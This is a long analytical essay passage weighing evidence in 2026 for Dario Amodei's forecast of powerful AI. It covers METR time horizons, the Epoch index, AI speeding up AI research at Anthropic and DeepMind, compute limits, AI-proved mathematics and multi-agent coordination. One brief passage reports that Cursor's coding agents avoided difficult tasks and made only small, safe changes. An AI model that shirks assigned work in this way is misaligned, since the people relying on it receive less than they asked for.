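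The figures had grown quickly by early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

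### Extrapolating to a working month

Suppose the best model had a horizon of four hours in November 2025, slightly less than the estimate for Opus 4.5. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve), so the horizon would have to grow about 42-fold, or 5.4 doublings, to reach it. The same calculation can start from the newest result, taking a working week as 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
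|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, November 2025 | 5.4 | 38 months (January 2029) | 22 months (September 2027) |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 2.1 | 14 months (January 2028) | 8 months (July 2027) |

The faster projection has been more accurate so far. An increase from 4 hours to 40 in a year is 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. Even the latest of the four dates falls within the two to five years that "a small number of years" suggests, so Amodei's forecast isn't especially bold by this measure.

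A model with a one-month horizon would complete about half of software tasks that take a person a month, if the tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Most jobs don't consist of such tasks, so this alone wouldn't confirm Amodei's forecast that AI will surpass most humans at most things.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI offers a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that a model doesn't have to take every test, because models can be compared indirectly through the tests that some of them share. The index can therefore cover years in which new benchmarks replaced ones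 that had become too easy.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 166 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 83. On any given benchmark, though, the same gap in scores always corresponds to the same change in the odds of success.

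Progress on the index looks like a straight line with a bend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that the slope of the frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models accounted for that change, and Anthropic's line steepened by about as much in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up when it began using RL on a large scale.

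A straight line here is compatible with METR's exponential. METR's formula depends on the logarithm of task length, so if models gain the same number of points each year, their horizon can multiply by the same factor each year. The two bends are harder to reconcile with Amodei's description of a smooth rise, but they favor his forecast because both made progress faster.

### Whether the curve will bend

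Exponential growth normally ends, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR's reply is a good reason not to guess where the ceiling is, but weak evidence that it is far away.

The data cannot rule out an S-curve with a high ceiling. If a pure exponential has reached E, an S-curve with a ceiling of K that started with the same growth is at about E/(1 + E/K). If E is 40 hours and K is 1,000 hours, or six working months, the S-curve is at 38.5 hours, and no current test could tell the two apart.

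But the same ceiling would hardly affect Amodei's forecast. It would add about a fifth of a doubling, or less than a month at the faster pace, to the time needed to reach a working month. An S-curve defeats the argument only if it levels off before the threshold. Amodei told Patel that "we are near the end of the exponential". In context, he seems to have meant that models are close to becoming a country of geniuses, not that progress is about to stall.

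### Tests that run out and wide error bars

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so they can't show exponential growth for long. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is typical. The newsletter Understanding AI lists GPT-3 at 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 at 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so 93% is roughly the limit for a model that doesn't cheat. Someone who followed only MMLU would conclude that AI stopped improving around 2024.

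Time horizons were supposed to avoid this problem, because tasks can always get longer, but METR ran short of long tasks. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. When METR added the next major Claude model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that METR estimated how long most of them take humans instead of measuring it.

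The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. An error that shifts all the points together raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

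Equal multiples of a time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between task lengths of two and thirty minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be an artefact. The artefact can't explain the past year's growth, which happened well beyond thirty minutes, where difficulty rises steadily again.

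### Work that software can't check

RL requires a way to score a model's work. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code, but it can't quickly measure whether a research direction was well chosen. If progress depends on RL, AI may improve quickly at checkable work and slowly at the rest, which includes much of what people do all day. Amodei partly shares this worry. He told Patel that his one "fundamental uncertainty" concerns hard-to-check tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. He is almost sure that models will learn to do them anyway, because Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from checkable tasks to others.

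METR tested this directly in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier, Faisal reports. There are still too few tasks of this kind to work out a doubling time for them.

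In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a broader criticism, using data from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do the work that employees actually give them. At 80% reliability, the agents' time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections that convert index scores into METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam thinks the gap is growing.

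OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March.

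Fitting METR's formula to those four numbers, with each band represented by its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam. The fit is crude, particularly at 80%, where it extrapolates far below the two bands. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some progress.

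If these numbers are roughly right, real work at OpenAI is about four doublings behind METR's tests at 50% reliability, a lag of less than two years. Dependable work is much further behind and may hardly be improving. Naam's objection is therefore strongest if "surpassing" people, in the forecast, includes being as reliable as they are.

### Data, chips and power

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human writing grows slowly. Patel and Han found that most of the efficiency gains in their experiment came from better data, and they point out that people can only select and clean a fixed stock so many times. Developers now train on text written by models, but Patel and Han didn't test how well this works. If it works poorly, they say, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall. They have no particular reason to expect that, and add that pretraining isn't the most important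 question for AI progress as a whole.

Compute has physical limits too. Quadrupling it every year for five years means using about a thousand times as much, and chip factories and power plants take years to build. Amodei acknowledges that events could interrupt the supply, and gives the example of an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the factories that make the most advanced chips.

Kaplan's statement is part of the answer. If better algorithms produced most of the recent gains, and most of the year's Claude models stayed under 10^26 operations, capability can grow without a matching rise in the compute for each training run. This answer is limited by the dependence on scale that Davidson describes, and by the compute researchers need for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow both algorithmic progress and the growth of training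 runs. AI may offset some of that slowdown by speeding up the research itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an outside analysis found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### A trend that changes its measure

Critics can fairly complain that supporters of the trend keep changing its definition, and that no result could count against them if they can always pick whichever measure is still rising. Supporters first pointed to pretraining loss, then to RL, and then to time horizons on a set of tasks that METR has had to extend. Pretraining loss has already proved a poor guide. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index to o3's 149, as oaoage reports.

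Amodei's answer about RL is reasonable, because his 2017 document wasn't specifically about language models and already named RL as an objective that could scale. Replacing a test that models have nearly maxed out is also legitimate, because the old test can no longer measure improvement. METR's longer tasks and Epoch's index make the replacement less arbitrary by linking old and new results. Still, the hypothesis is so general that almost no single disappointment could refute it. A slowdown in one kind of training could be attributed to a shortage of some other factor on the list.

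The better defence is a forecast with a measure chosen in advance, and Cotra made one on 14 January 2026. She predicted that the longest METR horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, and in November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is around her upper figure. The old exponential trend from 2019, with slightly fewer than two doublings a year, would have given less than 20 hours, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated 2026.

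## AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress in 2026 was faster than the trend of earlier years, and AI itself may be part of the reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a few weeks before the summit, Amodei wrote that extending the exponential trend probably underestimates future progress. Claude already wrote much of Anthropic's code, so each version helped Anthropic build the next one sooner. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself, though he mentioned none of this in his keynote.

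To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code for it, test it in a small experiment and put what works into the next big training run. An AI agent that writes the code shortens one of those steps, so the next model comes out sooner. That model can take over more of the work, such as finding out why a run failed or proposing the next experiment, which shortens the wait for the model after it.

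This loop is called recursive self-improvement, but companies use the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says "we are not there yet" and may never be. Google DeepMind's chief uses the term for AI that helps people build the next model. In this looser sense, recursive self-improvement had begun before Amodei spoke in New Delhi.

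### Amodei's estimate and Amdahl's law

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models were giving perhaps a 15 to 20% "total factor speed up", which seems to refer to the whole process of developing AI. Six months earlier he would have put the figure at 5%, which was too little to notice. He expected the gain to snowball, passing 25% and then 40%.

Patel doubted that the gains were large. He argued that if a good coding model helps a company build a better model, the company with the best one should pull ahead. Instead, the leading companies kept overtaking each other every few months. Amodei answered that a 5% advantage couldn't have shown up in the rankings, and that competitors use Anthropic's models too.

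Amodei also named a limit, Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 when he considered how much extra processors could speed up a calculation:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, s is how many times faster it gets, and S is the overall speed-up. Suppose programming is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so S is 1.8. Even instant programming would only double the overall speed. If AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times faster, S is 5.3.

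Amodei's estimate is modest by this formula. If half the work is programming, AI only has to make programming about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast to speed up the whole by 15 to 20%. Larger gains soon depend on speeding up the other half too. Once programming is ten times faster, the rest of the work takes up 91% of the new total time.

Ordinary software companies have already run into this limit. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using 300 million records of programming, task tracking and meetings. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times and found that coding productivity rose more than output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where people check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Amdahl's formula doesn't account for this kind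 of slowdown, where speeding up one step makes the next one slower.

### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure code output more than research progress. Amodei told Patel that the share of lines AI writes is "a very weak criterion".

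Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. The estimate uses a common economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and then multiplies the results. If coding and everything else matter equally, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa concludes, though colleagues at METR partly disagree, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that new code is as good and as concise as old code. If AI takes two lines to do what a person did in one, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a fourfold one, and researchers are exactly twice as productive.

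Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in May and found that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Patel gave Amodei an example of people misjudging their speed, a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself.

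In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential edition of the company's risk report was less definite. The confidential edition gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

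### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, without payment from the company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

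The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

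AI research can speed up for reasons other than AI's help. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of product that people invented. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it guesses AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

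The 80% figure matters most for the feedback loop, but it is the weakest number in the assessment. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was still free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that the redactions affected them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

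### Google DeepMind's figures and its chief's account

By September 2026 AI was making 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, according to a commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site. But AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction to complete only about 12% of the requests to merge code. In the other 88%, people still set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote important parts.

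The 12% figure shows how rarely AI works unsupervised, but it is a poor measure of how much time AI saves. A change that took an engineer three short messages is in the other 88%, even if the AI did nearly all the work. It would therefore be a mistake to put the 12% into Amdahl's formula, which would cap the speed-up at 1.14.

On 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu said people would keep overseeing this work, and he didn't claim that it runs without them.

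Neither the code figures nor the coverage of the interview shows how fast the company is progressing. AI may be essential to the work without changing its pace, if each improvement has become harder to find. Four releases in five weeks needn't mean faster progress either, since a company can release several versions of one advance. Kavukcuoglu's statement is therefore weaker evidence of a speed-up than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

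### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The calculation is roughly that progress sped up from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7. A 70% speedup is well above the 40% that Amodei mentioned in February, and five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

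Their main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a far stricter standard than the one in Amodei's keynote.

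They used several methods, and the dates below are for the superhuman AI researcher.

| What Lifland and colleagues extended | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent gains in "research taste", or judging which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
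| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data from one company. The restricted model is especially fragile. In August, its most aggressive version implied less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November, so the new date comes from a small set of unusual runs. If Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 times the old one, at the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic would give an AI speed-up of only 1.24, which would have surprised few people. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

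The group has revised its forecasts often, mostly in one direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

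### Compute or researchers

Forecasters disagree most about what happens when AI greatly increases the amount of research labour but the supply of chips grows no faster. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and training runs take time however good the ideas are.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even doubling the pace of progress implies an enormous increase in labour. At the rates in the previous section, algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling that pace means growing 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms must improve 144-fold, which is about 2.8 times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 times.

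Cotra then uses the Cobb-Douglas function again, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally. Research output is the square root of labour times compute, so raising output 2.8-fold with the same compute takes nearly eight times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, but it partly relies on the kind of self-report that METR criticised in May.

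The argument for a compute bottleneck is that extra labour can't shorten every delay. Huxiu's commentary notes that large training runs take months and gigawatts of power. It also predicts that each further gain will need many more experiments than the last, so self-improvement will start fast and then level off.

Under Amdahl's law, if waiting for experiments takes up 30% of the research process and AI can't shorten it, ten times the labour makes research 2.7 times as fast. A hundred times the labour makes it 3.3 times as fast, which is almost the ceiling. Under Cotra's assumption, which the Cobb-Douglas function represents, there is no ceiling, and the same increases make research 3.2 and 10 times as fast. The two sides' predictions nearly agree at the tenfold increase that Anthropic may have reached, so today's measurements can't show which is right.

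METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Those who think labour matters more can also argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers with better judgement waste fewer experiments. This helps less if the benefits of many improvements appear only in very large runs, as Davidson argued.

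If labour is the main constraint, progress compounds, because faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research again. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's dates would then be reasonable, and Amodei's one to two years might even be cautious. If compute is the main constraint, the speed-up levels off at perhaps two or three times the old pace, and further gains require more chips and power plants. The New Delhi forecast would still be on schedule, because even the slower, pre-2024 trend reaches month-long tasks by January 2028.

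AI could replace researchers despite a shortage of compute, but the same supply of chips would still limit its work. AI could therefore build its successor alone by the time Amodei predicts and still speed up progress much less than he expects.

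## The "country of geniuses in a data center"

Amodei expects a finished model to do an enormous amount of work even with a limited supply of chips, and he calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center". His prediction depends on how good each AI worker is, how fast it works, how many copies there are and how well they work together. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for some of these than for others.

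### From the essays to New Delhi

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* outlined what AI could do for the world if everything went well. He finds the term "AGI" imprecise and too tied to science fiction, so he wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He listed six properties it would have and summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In January 2026 he repeated the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time to describe a danger. He asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist.

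The table compares that list with the milder definition he gave in New Delhi.

| Property | The essays | The New Delhi keynote |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | "More capable than most humans at most things" |
| Tools | Everything a person working remotely has, including a mouse, a keyboard, video and the internet | Not mentioned |
| Independence | Works alone for hours, days or weeks and asks questions when necessary | "AI agents", with no length of task |
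| Body | None, but can control robots and laboratory equipment | Not mentioned |
| Numbers and speed | Millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed | "A set" of agents |
| Teamwork | Copies work separately or collaborate as people would | Agents "coordinate at superhuman speed" |

The New Delhi definition sets a higher standard for the agents' teamwork but a lower one for their ability. The lower standard creates a problem for the keynote because Amodei went on to promise cures for ancient diseases, and in his essays those cures depend on discoveries that only a tiny number of exceptional scientists make. Millions of workers who are merely better than most people could do much useful work without making such discoveries.

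Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at 50 million. According to the headline of *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In Amodei's essay, 50 million is the population of a single imagined country, and his estimate for what one cluster could run is only "millions".

### Why one model makes many workers

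A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters. Anyone who has the file can copy the model and all its skills in minutes, whereas training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first. The machines that trained the model can run many copies of it.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations over 100 days. The model has 10^11 active parameters, which are the ones it uses for any given token, and each needs about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition). The number of copies follows in four steps:

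- 10^26 operations ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second
- 2 × 10^11 operations per token
- 1.2 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 58 million tokens per second
- 58 million ÷ 10 tokens per second for each copy ≈ 5.8 million copies

The result is so large because training involves so much text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to correct every parameter. If the whole run were pretraining, the model would process about 170 trillion tokens, or 19 million a second. The same machines can process three times as many tokens per second when running the model.

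Ten tokens is about seven and a half words. Digital Watch timed Amodei's keynote at 146 words a minute, so each of these copies would write about three times as fast as he spoke.

Real numbers are lower. The calculation assumes that the chips are as efficient at generating text as at training, but when generating text they sit idle while parameters load from memory. Each copy also needs memory for its context, which Amodei described to Patel as the main difficulty in serving long contexts. The company will also want some of the machines for research. If the chips are a quarter as efficient and half of them are used for research, 5.8 million copies become about 720,000. A model with ten times as many active parameters would leave 72,000. However, a company can run more copies by using more machines than it used for training.

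Running fifty million copies at ten tokens a second would take 8.6 times the machines in the ideal case. Amodei told Patel that the industry's compute grows about threefold a year, a rate at which it would grow that much in two years. His figure is therefore high for one cluster in 2027, but not absurd for a few years later.

### Speed

A fixed set of machines can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The 58 million tokens a second would support 580,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Amodei based his range of 10 to 100 times human speed on models that read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds takes about 33 tokens a second, a rate at which the cluster could run 1.7 million copies in the ideal case. A cluster of this size could therefore only just run his "millions" of copies at the speed he described.

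Amodei isn't consistent about the speed. In the January essay, he repeats the range of 10 to 100 times human speed, then writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than people and, in the same sentence, that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

An AI that writes quickly can finish a job quickly only if nothing else delays it. Two jobs from September 2026 did not require anyone to grow cells, wait for a delivery or persuade a committee. In one, Claude took 11 days to translate a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had expected such a job to take years. In the other, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for the flow of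 fluids can break down. The agents took 88 hours and built on earlier human research, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026).

### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence that AI can do the work of a genius comes from mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly famous open problem for the first time. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The amount people contributed varied a lot between results.

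The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, all but the simplest zeros lie on a single line, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Claude failed to prove it in August, but the attempt produced a new result about the share of the zeros that must lie on the line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, while the people involved did little more than tell it to "keep going". The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author but gives more credit to the human role, stating that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and "guided the investigation". Anthropic says that Claude recommended having a human number theorist check the work.

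The successful proof relied more on human input. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wanted to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. The argument uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. If you can build one that vanishes m times at each of N points, then N is at most d/m, so a large m gives a tight limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times, because the idea depends on differentiation.

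Alpöge had found new ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the corresponding version of the real one. They considered linking constructions called theta lifts, each of which would stand in for one repeat. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, a number that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

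Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP three days after Alpöge's announcement. For a grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the new proofs show that no number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with the grid's size is enough for the permanent. Because two companies released proofs on the same day, hints from one gifted collaborator are unlikely to explain the result.

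On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. People had posed this question, like all the others, but answering it required inventing an object rather than proving an expected result.

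Few people expected any of this so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as recently as July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before the proof came, they expected it in about 2035.

### Proofs that few people can read

Amodei's definition requires AI to write "extremely good novels" as well as prove theorems, and the mathematical papers suggest that AI is weaker at writing. In August Alpöge used Claude to write a nearly 100-page paper that answered another old question by showing that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written" in Quanta Magazine.

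Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of prose, because the prose version he could generate ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four computer checks on the Lean code, all without errors. Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems, reached 265 pages in two days and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

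Few other fields have feedback as fast and reliable as these Lean checks, so it is hard to draw conclusions about them from mathematics. Williams thinks AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

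These two views are compatible, since neither settles what happens where testing is slow or impossible. Biology is a difficult case because its claims can be tested, but a test can take months. The mathematics shows that a model can have a new idea of the highest quality, which many people doubted a year ago, but not that it can choose well among ideas when only a few can be tested.

### Coordination

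Copies of a model should be able to work together easily. Patel pointed out that an AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy, and that an employer only has to vet one copy. Claude used this advantage on a small scale in the August work on the Riemann hypothesis, when it had 60 other copies of itself vet its ideas.

Larger projects have had more trouble. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini reports that they produced 100,000 lines for about $20,000, and that the result could compile the Linux operating system. But when they first tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having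 an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy ran into different bugs.

The software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on single projects. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes an early design in which all agents had equal status and reserved the files they were working on. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor did better with a hierarchy in which some agents planned and others carried out the plans, which is how people usually solve the problem.

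A team of agents helps only on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse. The models were older than today's, but stronger models still can't divide a job whose steps have to happen in order.

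Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the judgements of n copies is as good as asking this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The answer never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n gets. With a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are equivalent to about five independent judges. Amodei partly allows for this in his definition, since he expects groups of copies to be trained differently for different tasks. The copies' opinions would still vary much less than their number suggests. This matters a great deal in questions of judgement but little in mathematics, where Lean catches mistakes that all the copies miss.

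### The promise of cures

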